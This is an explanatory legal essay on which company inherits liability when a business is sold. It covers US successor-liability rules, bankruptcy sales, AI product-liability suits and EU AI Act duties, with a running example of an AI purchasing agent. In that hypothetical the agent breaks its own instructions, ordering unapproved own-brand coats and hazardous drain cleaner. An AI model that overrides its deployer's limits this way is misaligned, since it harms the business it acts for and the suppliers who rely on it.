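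A recent dispute over an office lease shows that inherited liability extends beyond injuries. Hunter Boot USA, the American arm of a British maker of Wellington boots, rented about two and a half floors of a building on West 57th Street in New York. Its parent went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, in June 2023. Two companies then bought Hunter Boot USA's assets. Marc Fisher bought the footwear stock, some fixtures and a piece of equipment, and Authentic Brands bought trademarks, domain names and other goods. Neither took over the lease. Within a few months Hunter Boot USA stopped paying rent, and the landlord sued both buyers.

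The trial court dismissed the claim against them because they had bought assets and had not agreed to take on the lease. In August 2025 an appeals court reversed that decision in *Avamer 57 Fee v. Hunter Boot USA*, with two judges dissenting. A summary by the New York Appellate Digest (2025) sets out the five factors that the majority considered in deciding whether a buyer is a mere continuation of the seller:

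- The buyer acquired all or substantially all of the assets.
- The sale left the seller effectively extinguished.
- The buyer took the same or nearly the same name.
- It kept one or more of the seller's officers, directors or employees.
- It continued the same business.

No single factor is decisive, and the list does not mention shared ownership. Glenn West, a lawyer, objects in *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability in U.S. Distressed Asset Purchase Transactions* that all five are present in nearly any sale of an entire business. He is particularly doubtful about the evidence for the last factor, which was that the buyers had used the leased offices for a few months while Hunter Boot USA still paid the rent. His criticism is fair, although the appeals court decided only that the landlord's allegations were enough for the case to continue. A New York trial court had taken a similarly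 broad view that April, holding in *Eloquence Corporation vs. Elba Jewelry Services, LLC et al* (2025) that the seller need not have formally dissolved.

Delaware's test is narrower. West quotes a 2023 Delaware decision requiring the buyer to be a continuation of "the same legal entity", so carrying on the same business is not enough. Delaware judges look mainly at whether the two companies have officers, directors or shareholders in common, and whether only one company remains after the transfer.

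Texas has gone further and abolished both mere continuation and de facto merger by statute. According to West, a court there may still undo a fraudulent transfer, but fraud is apparently not a separate ground for making the buyer pay the seller's debts, which leaves express assumption as the only ground. Matheson cites a similar Minnesota law, under which a buyer is not liable merely because a court considers it a continuation of the seller.

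| State | Ordinary debts, such as the supplier's invoice | Injuries from products the seller made |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Five factors, none of them decisive | Highest court rejected the product-line rule in 2006 |
| California | Mere continuation requires an inadequate price or people in common | Product-line rule |
| Michigan | Traditional exceptions | Continuity of enterprise, if the seller is unavailable |
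| Delaware | Buyer must in substance be the same legal entity | Traditional exceptions |
| Texas | Only debts the buyer expressly took on | Only liabilities the buyer expressly took on |

Suppose the competitor buys the retailer's shops, stock and brand for a fair price in cash, keeps most of the staff and leaves the retailer to wind up. The two companies share no owners or managers, and the contract excludes old invoices. Under New York law, the supplier's claim would have a reasonable chance of surviving a first attempt to dismiss it. Under Delaware law the supplier would probably lose, and under Texas law it almost certainly would.

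The competitor cannot reliably choose among these rules by incorporating in a convenient state. As Matheson explains, the law of the state of incorporation governs a company's internal affairs, such as shareholders' votes, but generally not claims by outsiders. In injury cases, most courts apply the law of the state most closely connected to the events, usually the state where the injury happened. Some courts have followed a clause in the sale contract that chooses a state's law, although the injured person never signed that contract. Courts may therefore disagree about whether a buyer with shops in twenty states inherited liability from the same purchase.

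### Buying from a bankrupt company

Buyers who want more certainty can buy from a company that is in bankruptcy. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear" of other people's interests in it, usually with a judge's approval. Courts have often read this to bar claims that the buyer inherited the seller's liabilities. Creditors must then seek payment from the bankrupt company's assets, including the proceeds of the sale. They may gain from this, since buyers generally pay more for a business if old claims cannot follow it.

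General Motors used such a sale after filing for bankruptcy on 1 June 2009. A new company, backed by the US Treasury, bought most of the business, and the judge's order protected the new company from most claims against the old one. In February 2014 the new GM began recalling cars because of a faulty ignition switch, which could turn off the engine while the car was moving and disable the airbags. Many of the cars dated from before the bankruptcy. Their owners sued the new company, which replied that the 2009 order barred their claims.

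The appeal led to *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), in which the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, accepted that a free-and-clear order can bar claims of this kind. But as Lavoie explains in a summary for the American Bankruptcy Institute, there was ample evidence that the old GM knew or should have known about the switch before it went bankrupt. The owners were therefore entitled to notice of the sale by letter or something equivalent, which they had not received.

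The bankruptcy judge had also found the notice inadequate but thought it made no difference, because he would have approved the sale anyway. But according to Dechert's *General Motors*, the appeals court could not say "with fair assurance" that the result would have been the same if the company had disclosed the defect and the owners had objected. The owners might have negotiated better terms, for example. The court held that the sale order could not bar their ignition-switch claims. Claims about the new GM's own conduct fell outside the order.

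The owners had won only the chance to argue that the new GM inherited the old company's liability. As the American Bankruptcy Institute pointed out, the court did not decide whether it had. The ruling does not affect most bankruptcy sales. It applies when the seller knew, or should have known, about a group of claimants and failed to tell them about the sale.

A buyer's protection can therefore depend on the seller's records. If the retailer were bankrupt, the purchasing agent's log would show the unpaid order for children's clothes, and the supplier should get notice of the sale. If the staff preparing the list of creditors didn't know the agent existed, they might leave the supplier out. The supplier could then argue that the court order approving the sale did not bind it, although it would still need a separate legal ground to make the competitor pay.

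### Transferable assets and stranded victims

States disagree largely over who should bear a loss when the company that caused it no longer exists. Supporters of the traditional rule say that a buyer should not pay for harm it did not cause. They add that businesses are easier to sell, and so more likely to reach owners who can run them well, when buyers know what liabilities they are taking on. Matheson stresses that the buyer's exposure has no limit. A company that pays $200,000 for a ladder business could lose everything it owns because of ladders it never made. New York's highest court cited the risk of "economic annihilation" for small firms when it rejected the product-line rule in 2006.

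Cupp replies that most of the cost will fall on the seller. A buyer that expects claims will offer less for the business and can spend the difference on insurance. Manufacturers would then have a reason to make safer products, because a bad safety record would lower the price of the company. The Alaska Supreme Court relied on this argument in a 2001 case about a defective rifle. The Michigan majority had made the related point in *Turner* that companies continued to merge even though mergers had always carried such liabilities, and that buyers could protect themselves with insurance, indemnities, money held in escrow or a lower price.

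Two other law professors, Richard Epstein and Marie Reilly, doubt that the cost will pass to the seller so easily. Epstein argues that some sales will not happen, and that shrewd owners will break up a company and sell the pieces to different buyers so that none looks like its successor. Both also question whether a buyer can insure against an unknown danger. Cupp and Frost answer that such dangers are rare and that courts seldom hold manufacturers liable for them.

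Neither side has much evidence about how buyers behave. Cupp and Frost see no sign that the product-line rule has caused serious problems in California, Pennsylvania or the other states that use it. That is somewhat reassuring, but a sale that fell through because of the rule would be hard to detect.

The case for making the buyer pay is strongest for someone like Ray, who had no dealings with either Alad company and could not have protected himself. It is weaker for the retailer's supplier, which chose to give credit and could have asked for payment on delivery. New York's five factors do not account for this difference, and in *Avamer* they helped a commercial landlord that could have asked for a larger deposit.

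Matheson proposes a federal statute to replace the state rules. A company that bought substantially all of another's assets would automatically take on its liabilities, and a company that bought less would take on only those it agreed to. The supplier and the competitor would both know who was liable, at least when a single buyer took the whole business. But Epstein predicts that owners will split the business between buyers, and the proposal would give them a new reason to do so. The dissenting judges in *Avamer* would have let the two buyers of Hunter Boot USA's assets escape liability because, in their view, the mere continuation exception does not apply when there is more than one buyer. The majority found no authority for such a limit and allowed the landlord to pursue both.

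## Applying inherited liability to an agent that keeps acting

Herbert Ray needed a special rule to make the new Alad pay because the old company had made his ladder before the sale. An AI agent keeps acting after a sale. If the competitor takes over the retailer's purchasing agent and keeps it running, the new orders are the competitor's own, and suppliers don't need a successor-liability rule to claim payment. Under the reasoning in *Moffatt*, it should not matter that another company set the agent up.

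Inherited liability still determines who pays for what the agent did before the deal closed, including harm discovered later. It also matters if neither company listed the agent, because they may disagree about which of them was running it.

Retiring the software does not end a company's liability for what the software did. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue a defamation suit against Google over false accusations that its Bard chatbot allegedly produced, according to Claims Journal (2026). Google had by then replaced Bard with Gemini.

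### The same orders under five deals

Suppose the purchasing agent mistakes demand from a short promotion for lasting demand and orders retailer-branded children's coats, spending its full $50,000 limit every week. Its instructions forbid own-brand orders without the purchasing manager's approval, but the suppliers don't know that. It orders $300,000 of coats in the six weeks before the sale closes and another $200,000 in the next four weeks, before anyone notices. The suppliers give 90 days' credit, and they can't sell the coats to anyone else because of the brand.

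As before, the competitor pays a fair price, shares no owners or managers with the retailer, and refuses to take on old debts if the type of deal allows it. The table shows who probably owes the suppliers. "Settled" means courts already apply the rule to ordinary debts, and "inference" means the answer extends existing rules to a new situation.

| Deal | $300,000 ordered before closing | $200,000 ordered after closing |
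|---|---|---|
| Share sale | The retailer, which the competitor now owns (settled) | The retailer (settled) |
| Statutory merger | The surviving company (settled) | The surviving company (settled) |
| Asset sale that lists the agent | The retailer (settled as a general rule, but exceptions vary by state) | The competitor (inference, fairly safe) |
| Asset sale that omits the agent | The retailer (settled as a general rule, but exceptions vary by state) | The retailer, and perhaps the competitor for coats it knowingly keeps (inference, uncertain) |
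| Bankruptcy sale | The bankrupt retailer, probably only in part (largely settled if the suppliers had notice) | Whichever company runs the agent (inference) |

Every row depends on the agent's orders binding the company running it. The law firm Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* explains that courts have enforced contracts made by automated systems, but US courts have not definitively ruled on an AI agent that exceeds its instructions. The coats fall under this open question because the agent exceeded its instructions.

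In both asset sales, the competitor pays the retailer for the coats already in stock, so the retailer should have some money to pay the suppliers. In New York, the suppliers might also have a claim against the competitor.

If the asset sale lists the agent, the competitor is liable for the later orders, even though the retailer wrote the instructions. The competitor may be able to recover the $200,000 from the retailer if the sale contract included a promise about the agent's condition, but that does not affect the suppliers' claim. Listing the agent also does not give the competitor permission to use the agent's logins. In a preliminary ruling in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent, a court treated Amazon's ban on automated access as controlling, even where the user had told the agent to act. The competitor could face a similar objection from the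 operator of the suppliers' portal if it runs the agent through the retailer's old account.

In a bankruptcy, US law generally gives suppliers priority for goods that the company received in the ordinary course of business during the 20 days before it filed. Suppliers who delivered the last few batches of coats could therefore recover far more than those who delivered the first. If the retailer keeps running the agent after filing, suppliers can argue that the new orders are a cost of the bankruptcy, which the retailer must pay before its ordinary debts, but that argument may fail if the court decides that the business never needed the coats.

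On these figures, the competitor and its subsidiaries owe $500,000 after a share sale or merger, $200,000 after an asset sale that lists the agent, and possibly nothing after an asset sale that omits it. But a buyer that avoids asking about agents in the hope of owing less cannot stop an agent that reads its stock database and sends coats to its shops, and it may end up in court over who was responsible.

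If the sale omits the agent, the agent may pay for the coats when the 90 days are up, before any court has ruled on the matter. The payment would come from the retailer's bank account, using money that the retailer needs for its other creditors.

Liability for harm that surfaces late can be harder to assign. If the agent emailed one supplier's confidential prices to another before the deal closed, the general rule leaves that claim with the retailer, which may have dissolved by the time the first supplier finds out. If the agent ordered unsafe pyjamas before the deal closed and the competitor sold them afterwards, an injured child's family could sue the competitor as the shop that sold them, even though the order was the retailer's act.

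### Suppliers who still trust the old agent

If an asset sale omits the AI agent, suppliers are left dealing with it because nobody has told them to stop. Under the rule of apparent authority, also called ostensible authority, a company is bound to outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent still acts for it. The rule developed for human agents. For example, if a company dismisses a salesman on Friday without telling his regular customers, it may have to honour an order he takes on Monday.

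The outsider's belief has to come from something the company did. The retailer gave the purchasing agent a portal account and a company email address, and for a year it paid for what the agent ordered. If it leaves both accounts working after the sale and tells nobody, a supplier has good reason to accept the next order. The $50,000 limit and the ban on own-brand orders don't protect the retailer, because the suppliers didn't know about them. The size of the orders is a better defence, since a supplier that normally sells the retailer $4,000 of socks a week should perhaps have asked before making $50,000 of coats.

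The suppliers have a weaker case against the competitor because it never appointed the agent. They could point out that the competitor now owns the brand on the emails and the shops that receive the deliveries. Their case would be stronger if the competitor had written to them after the purchase to say that ordering would continue as usual.

The suppliers could also rely on ratification. Venable describes this as a company accepting the benefits of an unauthorised act, or later approving it, when it knows the material facts. Suppose the competitor discovers the orders after its shops have sold $50,000 worth of coats, at the suppliers' prices, with another $70,000 worth on the racks and $80,000 worth still on the way. If it keeps selling the coats on the racks, it probably ratifies those orders and owes the $70,000. It can turn away the coats that have not arrived. It did not ratify the orders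 for the coats it had already sold, because it did not know about them at the time, but the suppliers could argue that it must pay a fair value for those coats.

Either company can prevent most of this by writing to the suppliers. Once a supplier knows that the old account is no longer authorised to act for the business, it can hardly claim to have relied on that account. The competitor can give this notice without knowing that the agent exists, by telling every supplier on the day of closing to accept orders only from a named new account.

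### California's bar on blaming the AI

A California law known as AB 316 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, it applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm, and bars them from arguing that the AI did so autonomously. If a supplier sued both companies in California, neither could defend itself by saying that the agent acted on its own.

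Maggy Krell, the state assembly member behind the bill, had chatbots in mind. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), she referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm. But the bill's wording is broad enough to cover the purchasing agent. The model's developer and the platform vendor developed the agent, the retailer used it, and the competitor also uses it if it keeps the agent running after the sale.

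The law firm Baker Botts calls AB 316 "narrow but targeted". It removes one defence, but the claimant must still prove a claim, and it contains no rule about successors. A competitor that bought the shops but not the agent can still argue that it never used the agent, although a court might take into account that its stock database prompted the orders.

Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. The competitor could try to show that the retailer's instructions or a change by the vendor led to the coats. To do so, it would need the old instructions, the logs and the dates of any model changes. If the retailer dissolved without handing these over, the competitor may have a valid defence that it cannot prove.

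### Why the product-line rule may not help

The retailer uses the purchasing agent but does not make or sell it, so California's product-line rule for defective goods is unlikely to apply when the retailer's business changes hands. The rule could matter when the vendor sells its business.

Suppose the agent orders industrial drain cleaner for the soap dispensers in the shops' washrooms, and a customer burns her hands. The vendor has since sold its platform to another software company and dissolved. The customer can sue the retailer, but if the retailer is insolvent she will want to sue the company that bought the platform.

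*Monarch Bay II v. Professional Service Industries, Inc* (1999), a California Court of Appeal decision, is a serious obstacle. From 1986 to 1989, South Coast Geologic Services did the soil engineering for a 450-unit apartment complex in Laguna Niguel and certified the sites of three buildings. Professional Service Industries (PSI) later bought all of South Coast's assets, including its goodwill, took over its leases, and hired its two shareholders and the rest of its staff. In 1992 the hillside gave way and damaged two of the buildings. The complex's owner sued PSI for South Coast's alleged negligence.

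The trial court found enough evidence for a jury to decide that all three reasons behind the *Ray* decision applied, including that the purchase had destroyed the owner's chance of recovering from South Coast. PSI still won without a trial, and the appeals court agreed. It held that the product-line rule rests on the policies behind strict liability for defective products and does not cover ordinary negligence.

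The building owner had argued that someone harmed by negligence is in much the same position as someone harmed by a defective product. The judges conceded that "in many respects, the distinction is without a difference", but they refused to extend the rule because buyers need to be able to predict the liabilities they are taking on and other states were moving away from wider liability. The decision left the owner with nobody to sue, and an injured customer would have little chance of recovering from the buyer if a court regards the agent as a service.

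*Monarch Bay II* also discusses an earlier case in which the seller was already bankrupt when the buyer acquired its assets, so the purchase did not destroy the claimant's remedy. A company that buys a failed vendor's platform could make the same argument.

Product liability typically covers physical injury or damage to property, as Sharkey (2024) notes in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The unpaid suppliers have lost only money, so their product liability claims would probably fail even if every court agreed that AI agents are products.

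### Whether an AI application is a product

The most important ruling in favour of treating AI as a product came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, had used chatbots on the Character.AI app for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that the app was a service.

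Florida's strict liability law does not define "product", so the court looked at how other courts had treated software. They were divided over social media, but several had distinguished an app from the ideas it conveys. In 2022, for example, a Florida judge treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product. The injured person claimed that the app's design had distracted a driver, and did not complain about any information in it.

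The court made the same distinction in May 2025, when it held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the chatbots' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Because the case was at an early stage, the court assumed that Garcia's allegations were true.

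An agent that buys things may fit this reasoning better than a chatbot. An order for drain cleaner is an action, so a vendor would struggle to describe it as an idea or expression. The customer could argue that the design was defective because the agent had no check on hazardous goods. The vendor would reply that it provides a continuing service, especially if its engineers adapted the agent to the retailer's systems. Sharkey quotes a California court that described a service as human action, judged by what is reasonable in the circumstances. No human chose the drain cleaner, but one bad choice among thousands of orders looks more like a lapse of judgement than a product defect such as a cracked ladder.

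Sharkey wants courts to drop the old distinction and treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a massive scale. Courts have gone only part of the way. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, April 2026) describes a general shift from treating software as a service to treating it as a product. But it also cites a California state judge who held in October 2023 that social media platforms are not products, while allowing negligence claims against them. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable, also for negligence.

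In California, negligence has been the easier claim to win against technology companies. Under *Monarch Bay II*, however, a buyer does not inherit liability for negligence through the product-line rule, which is a problem for anyone suing a vendor's successor.

Several pending cases may clarify the position. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated a group of suits against OpenAI, twelve according to the National Law Review, as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). McWaters and Stubblefield see this as a sign that courts are receptive, but a coordination order decides how the cases will be managed, not whether ChatGPT is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI denies ChatGPT is a product in three other suits, which concern a mass shooting at Florida State University. Google makes a similar argument about Gemini. According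 to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), it says the complaint describes design flaws but is really about what the chatbot wrote. If that argument succeeds, *Garcia* will be of little use in most chatbot cases, though the argument would do less damage to a claim about an agent's purchases.

### Licensing the technology and hiring the staff

*Garcia* also involved a kind of deal that merger law handles poorly, in which a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying its shares or its whole business. The start-up keeps its debts, customers and running software, but loses the people who understand the software.

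The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on the language model LaMDA at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. The two left that November and started Character Technologies. In 2023 Google began supplying the start-up with cloud computing. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to its model. Google rehired both founders and took on several other important employees. Garcia alleged that this left "a shell of a company".

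The traditional exceptions fit such a deal poorly. Character Technologies did not dissolve, and it could still use and license its own model. Google told reporters it held no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. A claimant would have trouble showing that Google was a mere continuation of a company that was still operating, or that the two had merged in practice.

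The court nevertheless let Garcia pursue two theories against Google, neither of which required Google to be a successor. The first was that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing hardware. Character Technologies' use of technology similar to LaMDA would not have been enough alone, because Google had made that technology public.

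The second theory, that Google aided and abetted the start-up's wrongdoing, requires actual knowledge and substantial help. The court found that Google's internal research on the dangers of LaMDA could support an inference of knowledge, and it distinguished Google's tailored cloud services from ones that anyone can use. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, cautions that evidence could have undone the finding about knowledge, for example by showing that Google reasonably believed the start-up had fixed the problems. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, Google said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that it had not created, designed or managed any part of the app.

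Sewell died about five months before the licensing deal, so the claims against Google depended on what it had allegedly done earlier, as the founders' employer and as a supplier. The court did not decide whether such a deal transfers liability. The deal came up mainly in the dispute over whether a Florida court had power over the founders. Garcia argued that it did because they had used the company as a front for themselves, and the court gave her time to gather evidence on that point.

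No higher court reviewed the ruling. The judge refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that the agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. The court papers did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. It is impossible to tell how much Google contributed or whether it would have lost at trial.

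The retailer's platform vendor could make the same kind of deal. If a large technology company licensed the platform and hired the engineers who had set up the purchasing agent, the vendor would still owe the retailer everything in the contract, but it might have nobody left who could find out why the agent was ordering coats. A change-of-control clause would probably not let the retailer end the contract, because the vendor's shares would not have changed hands. The retailer should ask for a right to end the contract if the vendor loses most of its engineers or licenses its core technology to a company that hires them.

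## European duties that attach to suppliers and users of AI systems

European rules on AI often attach duties to a role, so any company that supplies an AI system or uses one in its business has to meet them. A buyer that takes over the role takes on its duties, whether or not it is the seller's legal successor. In American law, by contrast, an unpaid creditor has to show why the buyer of a business should answer for the seller's debts. The European approach does less to settle liability for the past, because fines for old conduct and compensation for old injuries still depend on how the business changed hands.

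### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, places most of its duties on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. For the purchasing agent, the platform vendor is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer had built the agent itself, it would be both.

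Neither definition depends on how a company acquired the system. If an asset sale lists the agent, the competitor becomes the deployer as soon as it uses the agent. After a share sale, the retailer remains the deployer under its new owners. The definition of a deployer is harder to apply if an asset sale omits the agent, because a deployer must use the system "under its authority" and both companies may think they have no authority over it. The account and credentials would suggest that the retailer is the deployer.

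### Which agents are high-risk

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems, and an agent can qualify as one in two ways. Annex I lists EU safety laws for products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and an AI system that serves as a safety component of such a product is usually high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring and managing workers, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. An agent that ranks job applicants is therefore high-risk. A system used in an Annex III area can be exempt if it performs only a minor task, such as sorting files by date, but not if it profiles people.

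Buying stock is on neither list, so the purchasing agent is not high-risk, even though it spends up to $50,000 a week without approval. The Act grades systems by the danger they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, not by how much money they control or how long they have run unattended.

The Act's transparency rules still cover the agent. They have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Providers must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty falls on the vendor because the agent emails suppliers.

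The high-risk rules do not apply yet, because an amendment of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* says the delay covers the sections on classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not mention the separate section on registration, but a duty to register high-risk systems can hardly operate before the rules for classifying them apply.

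Systems already in service on those dates get further relief. According to a timeline by SAIG, they generally do not have to comply at once unless someone substantially modifies them. The buyer of an old hiring agent therefore has a reason to leave it unchanged, which may not be the safest choice when the buyer does not understand the software.

Once the rules apply, a deployer of a high-risk agent must assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. This comes close to requiring a responsible person. If that person leaves, the company still has the duty and must assign someone else.

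### When a deployer or buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it has to help the new provider. The July amendment, as the European Commission's *Article 25* shows, specifies that the original provider must, where relevant, hand over enough technical documentation to assess compliance, explain the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give access for testing. Marriott lacked these things when it took over Starwood's database.

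A vendor can avoid the duty to help by clearly specifying that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A line in its standard terms may be enough, and many vendors will presumably add one. A vendor that does have to help can still protect its trade secrets.

Article 25 does not mention the sale of a provider's business. Suppose a German software company buys a hiring agent and its brand from a vendor that then dissolves. If the buyer puts its own name on the agent or substantially modifies it, it becomes the provider. It would probably also be the provider for any new customers. But if it keeps the old brand, changes nothing and only serves existing customers, none of the article's three conditions for becoming a provider clearly fits. A regulator could argue that the system carries the buyer's trademark, since the buyer now owns the old brand. A merger causes less difficulty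 because the surviving company takes over the old provider's legal position.

It is also uncertain which changes count as substantial. The Act's definition covers a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. If the provider plans in that assessment to replace the underlying model every year, the replacement need not count. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility is divided between suppliers.

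### Documents, representatives and the register

A provider of a high-risk system must keep its technical documentation, quality management records and declaration of conformity available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, each member state must set the conditions under which these documents stay available if a provider established there goes bankrupt or closes during that time. The Act does not prescribe a public archive or make the bankruptcy trustee responsible, so there could be 27 different arrangements.

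These documents describe how the provider designed and checked the system, but they would not show what it did on a given day. That information is in the logs, which need only be kept for six months, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*. An investigator who arrives two years after a takeover might find a complete technical file but no record of the decision in question.

Providers outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they supply a high-risk system there. The aim, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 82*, is that someone in the EU can "under all circumstances" give the authorities the information they need. The representative keeps the provider's contact details and a copy of the documents for ten years, and answers the authorities' questions. According to Friedl (2025), a provider without a representative risks a fine of up to €15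 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and representatives can also be fined.

The European Commission's *Article 22* requires a provider's representative to end its mandate if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, and to tell the authorities at once. A failing vendor that has stopped monitoring its product is likely to be breaking the rules, so it could lose its representative just when the authorities most need one. Article 22 does not say who replaces the representative, or what happens to the mandate if the provider ceases to exist.

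Providers or their representatives must also register themselves and most Annex III systems in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that, under the original text, this included systems that the provider had judged exempt from the high-risk rules. An ordinary purchasing agent does not have to be registered.

### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) includes software in its definition of a product, whether customers install it or use it online. American courts still disagree about whether an AI application is a product. The directive treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

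The protection is for people, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property (unless it is used only for work) and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The customer who burned her hands on the agent's drain cleaner could claim under it, but suppliers with unpaid invoices for coats could not. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same distinction for companies that sell agents under their own brand, which will have to pay for injuries but not for money that an agent loses.

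The new directive covers only products that first reach the EU market, or go into use there, after 9 December 2026. The purchasing agent has already been running for a year, so it would still fall under the 1985 directive, where lawyers disputed whether software was a product. A substantial modification after that date would bring the agent under the new directive, which treats a substantially modified product as a new one.

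Under the old rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it had supplied the product. This defence suits AI agents poorly because a vendor can change them as often as every week after supplying them. The new directive therefore treats a product as still under the manufacturer's control while the manufacturer can update it. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that come from its updates, from a lack of updates needed for safety, or from substantial modifications it makes or permits. A recital adds that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

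The directive has no rule on who inherits a manufacturer's liability when it sells its business. However, it treats as a manufacturer anyone who presents itself as one by putting its name on a product. This could matter more for software than for Alad's ladders, because the new Alad company could not relabel ladders already sold, while a company that buys an agent platform can put its name on every customer's login page. The buyer would then arguably be the manufacturer of agents that the old vendor had supplied. It would also be liable for defects in its own updates. If it keeps the old brand and does not change the software, its liability for an old defect depends on national law.

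Under the directive, a company that develops a product for its own use is also a manufacturer. In *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian developer advises that using software internally does not make a business its manufacturer. That is right for software bought from a vendor, but a retailer that builds its own agent should not rely on this advice.

### Who else an injured person can sue

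If the manufacturer is out of reach, the directive offers other defendants:

- The manufacturer of a defective component, which might be the developer of the agent's model, is liable alongside the manufacturer of the whole product.
- If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, a company that handles at least two of storage, packing, addressing and dispatch is liable, though this will rarely help with software.
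- If nobody can identify any such company in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one, or names its own supplier, within a month of being asked. Some online marketplaces are in the same position.

When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies cannot use a contract to limit what they owe that person.

This list works well when the manufacturer is foreign or hard to identify, but less well when the manufacturer has no money. A reseller that promptly names a bankrupt German vendor has met the directive's requirement, even though the name does not help the injured person get compensation. The list may also include no one in Europe to claim against when an American vendor sells subscriptions directly to European companies. The subscribing company is a user and not an importer, and the vendor needs no representative under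 the AI Act for an agent that is not high-risk.

If every liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist, Article 8 allows member states to use an existing compensation scheme or set one up, preferably without public money, but doesn't require them to. In a country without a scheme, the customer with burned hands would have to rely on an ordinary negligence claim against the shop.

An injured person has three years to sue from the time they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company they could hold liable. The last condition helps people who cannot work out who owns a business after several takeovers. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but ordinary updates do not.

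Poor record-keeping is also riskier for companies than before. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, and must presume the product defective if the defendant does not comply. The defendant can try to rebut the presumption, but it would need the evidence it failed to produce. A buyer that never received the old logs could say that it had nothing to disclose. The court might still ease the claimant's burden of proof because the system is so complex, and the buyer would have little evidence to use in response.

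### How far member states have got

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to turn the directive into national law, and many were slow to do so. The first adopted its law around the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in June that about a third had published draft bills. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October, and it was published on 27 October. Austria's justice ministry sent its draft to parliament only on 23 October, and Januschewsky found on 4 December that the government had still not introduced a bill.

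The delay matters because a directive binds governments, and one private party generally cannot enforce it against another until there is a national law. Courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. Until Austria acts, an Austrian customer injured by a new AI agent may have to argue that software is a product, while a German customer would not.

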